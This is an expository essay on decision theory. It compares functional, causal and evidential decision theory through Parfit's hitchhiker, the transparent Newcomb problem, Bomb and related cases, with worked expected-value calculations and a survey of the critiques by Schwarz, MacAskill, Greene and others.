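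In a case called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The FDT agent reasons that her answer affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound and gains her nothing. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller's answer does affect whether she gets out of the desert.

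### Looking at a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to leaving the $1,000 behind in Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem. The predictor in that problem acts on a prediction of what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and its predictions are right 99% of the time. Their FDT agent, Fiona, finds a million dollars in the large box.

CDT and EDT agents who see that the box is full reason that taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Fiona, an FDT agent, instead compares the two possible outputs of her decision function for the observation "full". If the box is empty, she will take the $1,000, since leaving it would gain her nothing.

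Suppose the output is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and Fiona leaves with $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor gets it wrong, and Fiona finds an empty box and leaves with nothing.

$$0.99(1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01(1{,}000) = 990{,}010$$

Suppose instead that the output is "both boxes". With probability 0.99 the predictor leaves the box empty and Fiona gets $1,000. Otherwise she finds it full and takes everything.

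$$0.99(1{,}000) + 0.01(1{,}001{,}000) = 11{,}000$$

So she takes one box. (Anyone checking the paper should know that it misprints part of the second sum as "$110,00", where it should have $10,010, the contribution of the full-box case. The line that introduces the calculation also conditions on the box being full, which the calculation itself does not do.)

This is odd because Fiona can see the money. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably be looking at an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but point out that the CDT agent also imagines something strange, since she assumes that a predictor who is almost never wrong has made a mistake on just this occasion.

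To get from the boxes to the desert, subtract $1,001,000 from every payoff.

| With the boxes | Payoff | Less $1,001,000 | In the hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, takes one | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Rescued, pays |
| Full, takes both | $1,001,000 | $0 | Rescued, refuses |
| Empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Left in the desert |

The expected values shift by the same amount, to −$10,990 and −$990,000, and exactly match the hitchhiker's figures. Subtracting a constant from every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected value, so the difference in payoffs cannot lead a theory that maximises expected value to treat the two problems differently. The match assumes that the driver identifies payers and refusers with equal accuracy. It also leaves out the option of walking away from both an empty box and the $1,000 beside it, which has no counterpart in the hitchhiker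 problem.

Paying may not require all of FDT. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare the theories by where each one intervenes and whether it conditions on what the agent has seen. They find that an agent leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem because it chooses a decision rule without conditioning on the observation, not because of FDT's wider notion of dependence. A version of CDT that chooses this way also recommends taking one box, because the agent's rule causally influences the prediction, while a version of FDT that conditions on the observation recommends taking both. The wider notion matters in a prisoner's dilemma against the agent's twin, where FDT recommends cooperating and the modified CDT recommends defecting.

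An agent who holds her arrival fixed while she weighs paying against refusing does not pay, whichever notion of dependence she uses. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes what seems to be an exception, an agent who uses Yudkowsky's older timeless theory and pays even without the updateless feature. But when that agent imagines refusing, she imagines that she would have died in the desert, so she is not holding her arrival fixed.

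### Paying the driver and taking both boxes

Many people want to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these intuitions differ because of how the problems are described. The most vivid detail in the box problem is the visible money, while in the hitchhiker problem it is the prospect of dying in the desert. The hitchhiker problem also has moral overtones, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust, and that the apparent oddness of one-boxing is only weak evidence against it.

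The moral explanation seems the better of the two, but it doesn't help them as much as they suggest. Refusing to pay cheats the driver out of $1,000, whereas leaving $1,000 in a box benefits nobody. Someone who pays out of honesty or gratitude is responding to this real difference between the cases. But she isn't the agent in the table, because she values keeping faith with the driver and the table gives that no value. *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* addresses this reader in a footnote, asking whether she would still survive if she were an ideal selfish agent. Once honesty is set aside, it is hard to say how strong the intuition in favour of paying is.

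Yudkowsky and Soares start from the appeal of paying and use the equivalence to try to make one-boxing look less strange, but a reader can also reason in the other direction. They report that most people who consider the transparent boxes think it rational to take both, and a reader who is sure that this is rational can infer that a purely selfish traveller should refuse to pay. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, who favours CDT, treats the transparent boxes as a case where FDT gives a highly counterintuitive answer. The equivalence shows that paying and one-boxing are either both right or both wrong, so Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to show that both are right.

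### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments, all stated for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The first is based on precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew they would face the problem would bind themselves to take one box, which by MacDermott and colleagues' figures raises their payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to be predictably the kind of agent who does it without being bound. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, and an agent who would act the same way anyway gets the same result without it.

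This argument assumes that a good reason to bind oneself to an act is also a good reason to perform it, which Parfit used the drugged homeowner to deny. Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on Yudkowsky's earlier requirement that a correct theory endorse its own use, which CDT fails to meet. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that it fails and hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

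The argument from the value of information starts from the common economic principle that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because if she can't see inside, she is back in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. Similarly, if an EDT traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker had to authorise or refuse the payment before learning whether she was in the city or still in the desert, she would authorise it. Doing so would be evidence that she was in the city. Learning that she has arrived makes her refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves her behind.

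This argument works only against EDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she has no reason to buy one. The argument also assumes that the commonplace still holds when someone else is predicting how the agent will respond to what she learns. It often fails in games, because a player can lose when others know she has seen something.

The third argument is that FDT agents get more utility. A competent predictor can work out that CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, so those agents almost always find the large box empty, while FDT agents almost always find it full. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone, whatever theory they hold, would be glad to hear that a daughter they love followed FDT. It would be strange if they had to hide textbooks from her because learning the correct theory might make her worse off.

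They give this argument the most weight because they think the other two depend on it. If binding or blindfolding oneself were the only way to get more utility, they would endorse it. They think an agent's need for such measures counts against her theory only because another theory gets the same results without them.

The traditional reply is that refusing dominates paying, because a traveller already in the city is $1,000 richer if she refuses, whatever the driver has done. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives, since it holds the driver's judgement fixed while the act changes. If the judgement changes with the act, the traveller does better by paying. They argue that every theory has its own version of dominance, so the principle can't decide between theories, and they instead compare how much utility each theory's followers get.

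That comparison also depends on which travellers it counts. Among everyone who meets the driver, FDT travellers do better on average. Among those who reach the cash machine, the few refusers whom the driver wrongly expected to pay are $1,000 richer than the payers. Yudkowsky and Soares count everyone, including the refusers left in the desert, and remark that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." Their critics dispute whether this is the right comparison.

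The argument also applies only to what Yudkowsky and Soares call fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how she reaches her decision. Without this limit, the argument would imply that people should choose alphabetically if a predictor rewarded them for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would accept that. The hitchhiker problem seems fair, since the driver cares only about being paid. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition of fairness. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, and they don't claim to have proved that none exists.

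### Where the graph comes from

An agent needs the graph *G* to apply the FDT formula. For causal graphs, the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer the arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT also needs an account of when two functions are similar enough to vary together, since a driver who reads faces doesn't run an exact copy of the traveller's reasoning.

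Like Dai's theory, FDT requires the agent to suppose that a function gives an output it does not give. Philosophers call this a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different function, because she would still have to imagine every predictor of her actual function responding as though that function were the different one.

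They consider the problem technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. MacDermott and colleagues are less comfortable with the problem, and write that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know, "even in principle".

The gap matters little in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the story supplies the important arrow by stipulating that the driver reads travellers correctly 99 times in 100. MacDermott and colleagues also think that a version of EDT that chooses a decision rule without conditioning on the observation is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent using this version would still pay the driver, and she could estimate its probabilities by watching how drivers treat travellers who follow different rules, without any theory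 of counterpossibles.

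## Where defenders and critics of paying disagree

At the cash machine, the traveller knows that the driver has already picked her up. Under UDT and FDT, she should still pay, because a traveller who refuses would probably still be in the desert. Many philosophers think this is a mistake because she would be acting on a danger she has already escaped.

### Ignoring what one already knows

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You are certain that you will never face anything like this again, so refusing can't deter anyone. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom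 get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you can no longer avoid the blackmail. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. She should pay the $100 and take Right according to CDT and EDT,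 but take Left according to FDT.

The arithmetic behind FDT's answer is short. An agent whose policy is to take Right loses $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case she burns. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars, the policy of taking Left is better when

$$\frac{D}{10^{24}} < 100$$

or when *D* is below 10<sup>26</sup>. At the $1,000,000 that the hitchhiker puts on her life, the policy of taking Left costs a billionth of a billionth of a dollar on average. (An agent who thought burning worse than losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars could follow FDT and take Right.)

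MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

Several commenters on his essay point out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Once in the city, the traveller is certain that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000. Anyone who accepts the principle is therefore already committed to saying that she should refuse, so it can't serve as a neutral premise in the dispute over paying. One commenter, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, adds the example of a bet on a fair coin. A predictor stakes two dollars against the agent's one, but will pay after losing only if she predicts that the agent would do the same. An agent who pays her losses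 gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor doesn't pay her when she wins.

Abram Demski, a researcher on updateless theories, compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that it was a bad bet. Demski would judge her choice by the probabilities that held before she looked. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found he prefers hummus should still choose avocado. Demski answers that "choose whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, and that it beats "always choose avocado" even by the earlier probabilities.

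MacAskill's description of Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its choice reveals nothing about what the agent would do on seeing one, and even an updateless agent can take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) stipulates that the predictor asked what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Some defenders then say that the agent can't rule out being the simulation herself. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, whereas the agent knows that she is conscious. But a commenter on LessWrong points out that if she can tell the difference, it could affect her choice, and the simulation would be a poor guide to what she would choose.

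Someone who thinks the traveller should pay need not accept FDT's verdict on Bomb. The traveller who pays is far better off than she would probably have been if she were disposed to refuse. The agent who burns in Bomb would have lost only $100 if she had been disposed to take Right. Gauthier's 1994 test asks whether honouring a commitment leaves a person better off than never having made it. By that test, an agent should pay the driver, pay the blackmailer and take Right in Bomb. Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that Gauthier's later view does well in problems involving assurances but badly in those involving threats.

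A case from Bentham's Bulldog is harder for anyone who responds this way. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if she predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut it off. Gauthier's test gives the same result, provided that waking up was worth losing a leg. As in the hitchhiker case, you have already received the benefit when you decide whether to make the sacrifice, but here nobody gains from it. If paying the driver seems right and cutting off the leg seems crazy, some of the appeal of paying probably comes from what the traveller owes the driver, which the calculations leave out.

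*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Schwarz and MacAskill, compares Bomb to ransomware. Hackers mostly leave a company alone if they expect it never to pay, but they occasionally misjudge one, and it loses its data. The post summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy." Its author doubts that the word "rational" can settle who is right.

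### Counting who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares would settle the disagreement by results, since they hold that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that CDT agents get more if one compares agents who face the same decision, such as those already at the cash machine, while FDT agents get more if one compares whole lives, including which decisions each agent gets to face. He agrees that an engineer building an agent would care about whole lives. But he thinks that comparing agents decision by decision, across many problems and however those problems arose, is a better test of rationality, though he says he can't prove it.

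He also argues that FDT agents can have worse lives. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life.

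A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the story can't be true of every generation, because some first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children. The commenter added that if the father's choice only probably matches the son's, FDT still lowers the chance of never existing. Schwarz had meant the probabilistic version, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. They do better statistically only if people who were never born count as having done badly, a question that doesn't arise for the travellers who die in the desert.

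In Procreation, FDT credits the son with the benefits of his father's decision, whereas the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker benefits from her own disposition, which the driver sees. Greene separates the two cases by arguing that we should test decision theories as pharmacologists test drugs, which requires choosing an independent variable. If the variable is the act, the experimenter holds the prediction fixed and finds that taking both transparent boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the variable is the agent's decision theory, the experiment begins before the prediction, when she could still adopt a theory, and agents whose theory recommends one box usually leave with the million. By the same reasoning, a theory that recommends paying does better in Parfit's hitchhiker. But when the prediction precedes the agent's birth, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says the experiment would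 then test whatever produced her, which rules out crediting the son in Procreation.

Greene tests theories because he finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap. He thinks that among decision makers with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should tend to do best. He calls theories built on this idea "success-first". He suspects that none of them does best in every problem, and he leaves open whether FDT delivers what it promises.

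He also sharpens Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a "fair problem" by excluding cases where the reward depends essentially on which theory the agent uses. Parfit's hitchhiker counts as fair under this definition, but a case where a demon kills everyone who follows CDT does not. Such a case is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug would be no evidence against the drug.

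Schwarz thinks a defender of CDT can still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on a box whose contents she can't control. Demski avoids the word "unfair" by drawing each problem as a game tree with one player. The probabilities are fixed at the start, and the best available policy is the one with the highest expected value. In the hitchhiker's tree, that policy is to pay. CDT also requires a policy to be best from each later point in the tree, and paying doesn't meet that requirement. The two sides can therefore agree on all the probabilities and expected values but disagree about whether to impose the extra requirement.

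Noah Topper tried to settle the disagreement with a simulation. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT, play the transparent Newcomb problem, which Topper treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker. The boxes hold 1,000 and 10,000 units of utility, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Every agent plays 100 rounds per generation. Agents with high scores are then more likely to reproduce, those with low scores are more likely to die, and a few switch theory at random. FDT agents soon took over, even when every agent started with CDT.

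Topper then drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly came to dominate in three of six runs. The algebra explains why it need not always do so. With *H* in the large box, *L* in the small one and accuracy *p*, a policy of taking one box is better only when

$$p > \frac{H}{2H-L}$$

Below that, FDT agents also take both boxes, and neither group has an advantage. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, where agents received an imperfect signal of each other's type, FDT agents gained an advantage once the signal was about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they defected.

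The simulation shows that the advantage doesn't require a near-perfect predictor, but it can't be used to choose between Schwarz's two measures. Topper scored agents over their whole lives from the start, including the rounds in which they found the large box empty. With the original payoffs, FDT agents average 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents reproduce more. The simulation also assumes that CDT agents care only about their own payoffs, an assumption that Schwarz rejects.

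### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

If the traveller's decision function returns "pay", FDT still requires her to consider what would have happened if it had returned "refuse". This is a counterpossible, a conditional that supposes something impossible, and Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to reason with one. Mathematicians who suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, stop once they derive a contradiction, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the traveller's supposition works the same way, it implies both that the driver left her behind and that he drove her home.

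The traveller's probabilities are also a problem. While she supposes that the function returns "refuse", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that it returns "pay". She would then violate the laws of probability by being certain of the premises and denying what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt James Joyce's theorem, which derives CDT's formula from constraints on rational preference, but that theorem assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent. Schwarz also asks what else the traveller should hold fixed. If changing one output could change the function's answers to other problems, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

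Demski concedes that the difficulty is serious. A method called logical induction assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, which lets an agent be uncertain about what her own function returns. So far, though, it supports only roughly the kind of supposition EDT uses, in which she asks what she would expect if she learned the output. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, which gives the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem.

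Schwarz suggests a simpler repair. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a given act, which involves nothing impossible. This would work in the hitchhiker case, because travellers who would pay and travellers who would refuse are both possible, and the driver can usually tell them apart.

CDT's suppositions have their own critics. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls counterfactuals notoriously difficult to interpret, and objects that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as rough aids to thought instead of formal mathematical objects. It proposes rebuilding decision theory on the structural equations statisticians use. Demski argued that CDT must also suppose mathematical falsehoods because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew the argument. CDT still has the advantage that people can test a causal claim by flipping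 a switch to see whether a light comes on, whereas they can't change the output of a fixed function.

MacAskill also questions whether there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed there, and nothing in the machinery determines which is the case. He adds that if part of the US economy happened to match an agent's algorithm, FDT would have her imagine the economy changing with her decision.

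*Pragmatic FDT* gives up on defining when two decision processes are the same. Its agent starts from CDT's recommendation and looks for processes that probably match her own once she relabels inputs and outputs. She checks for a match by comparing code, trying to make the two processes diverge, or examining a predictor's record. She then works out which policy would benefit her most given each match, weighted by the probability that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if she expects to gain. Relabelling lets her match processes that differ only in their minus signs. She can ignore the economy because nobody has found a match between it and her decision process, let alone a way to benefit from one.

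This seems a good answer to the calculators, but the post's verdict on human predictors is odd. According to the post, an agent facing a perceptive person who relies on gut feeling should usually take both boxes, and Parfit's driver is such a person. Yet by the post's own weighting, the traveller needs very little evidence to adopt a policy of paying him. Suppose his judgement depends on her decision with probability *q*, and he otherwise decides without regard to it. Paying gains her $999,000 in the first case and costs her at most $1,000 in the second, so it is the better policy once *q* exceeds 0.1%.

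MacAskill also points out that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor goes by eye colour, and several of its defenders accept this. MacAskill thinks this recommendation undermines much of the theory's motivation, since the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be correct once we assume that agent and predictor depend on the same function. This doesn't answer the critics, who doubt that there is a fact about whether the two depend on the same function.

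### From a good disposition to a rational act

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT and still call the payment irrational. His "global" CDT applies the standard of expected utility to everything, including acts, rules and character. On this view, the best kind of person to be in the desert is one who pays, but the best act in the city is to refuse. This is close to Parfit's position. MacAskill objects only to the phrase "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

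Yudkowsky and Soares's precommitment argument holds that if a commitment is worth making, it is rational to act on it. They don't put it in Parfit's terms, but it can be compared with G2, under which a belief worth acquiring makes the act it recommends rational. Parfit's coconut story is a problem for both views, and it closely resembles Bomb. In each case, someone dies by sticking to a policy that was worth adopting, because the master's memory lapses in the coconut story and because the predictor makes a rare error in Bomb.

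Their argument requires a correct theory to endorse its own use, which G2 does not. Demski points out that CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT as their procedure for later problems, while FDT agents would keep FDT. This would not persuade Parfit, who held that S could be true even if it implied that people should believe another theory. Whether a theory is defective if it doesn't endorse itself depends on what a theory of rationality is for. Bentham's Bulldog says that its purpose is to identify sensible acts, and that how to program an AI is a separate question. A LessWrong commenter objected that Bentham's Bulldog was winning the argument by definition. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who builds self-endorsement into the meaning of "rational".

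Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If someone in a prisoner's dilemma cares about the other player's sentence as much as her own, she will cooperate under CDT. A proud man who would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will avoid him. Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

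In the hitchhiker case, concern for others is not quite enough to make CDT recommend paying. A traveller who values the driver's money exactly as much as her own is indifferent to handing it over. If she also feels some gratitude, or dislikes breaking her word, CDT recommends that she pay. The driver can see this in the desert, so she gets her ride. Paying may still be irrational under S, which judges acts only by whether her own life goes better, but it is rational under CDT, which takes her preferences as given. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this changes the question, because their traveller is selfish by stipulation. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but he denies that this makes its recommendations correct.

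*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a truce. It asks the reader to make a "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. The traveller who has made it thinks that paying is irrational and pays anyway, out of loyalty to her past self. The post says that this gives the same practical advice as FDT without any claim about changing the past. It accepts the cost as well: its agent weeps over the choice for a long time, and then takes the box with the bomb. Whether a person could really keep such a commitment it treats as an empirical question. (Its author offers the framing to sceptics and thinks that the usual defence of FDT is closer to the truth.)

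In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a more modest view, in which a "resolute chooser" acts on plans that she actually made. Greene objects that she does no better than a CDT agent when nobody warns her of a prediction, since she has had no chance to resolve to do anything. The hitchhiker does get that chance, because the driver questions her before he decides whether to give her a ride. She can resolve to pay then, and needs no commitment covering situations she never foresaw.

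If a resolution is enough, a CDT agent in the desert can make one too. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asks why defenders of FDT let an agent bind herself by deciding to follow FDT, but assume that a CDT agent cannot bind herself psychologically. The traveller who has bound herself can still ask, at the cash machine, why she should honour the resolution now. If she values loyalty to her past self at more than $1,000, paying is rational under CDT, as it is for Schwarz's agent. If she doesn't value it but can't bring herself to walk away, she is like Parfit's trustworthy man, and Parfit would call her payment irrational.
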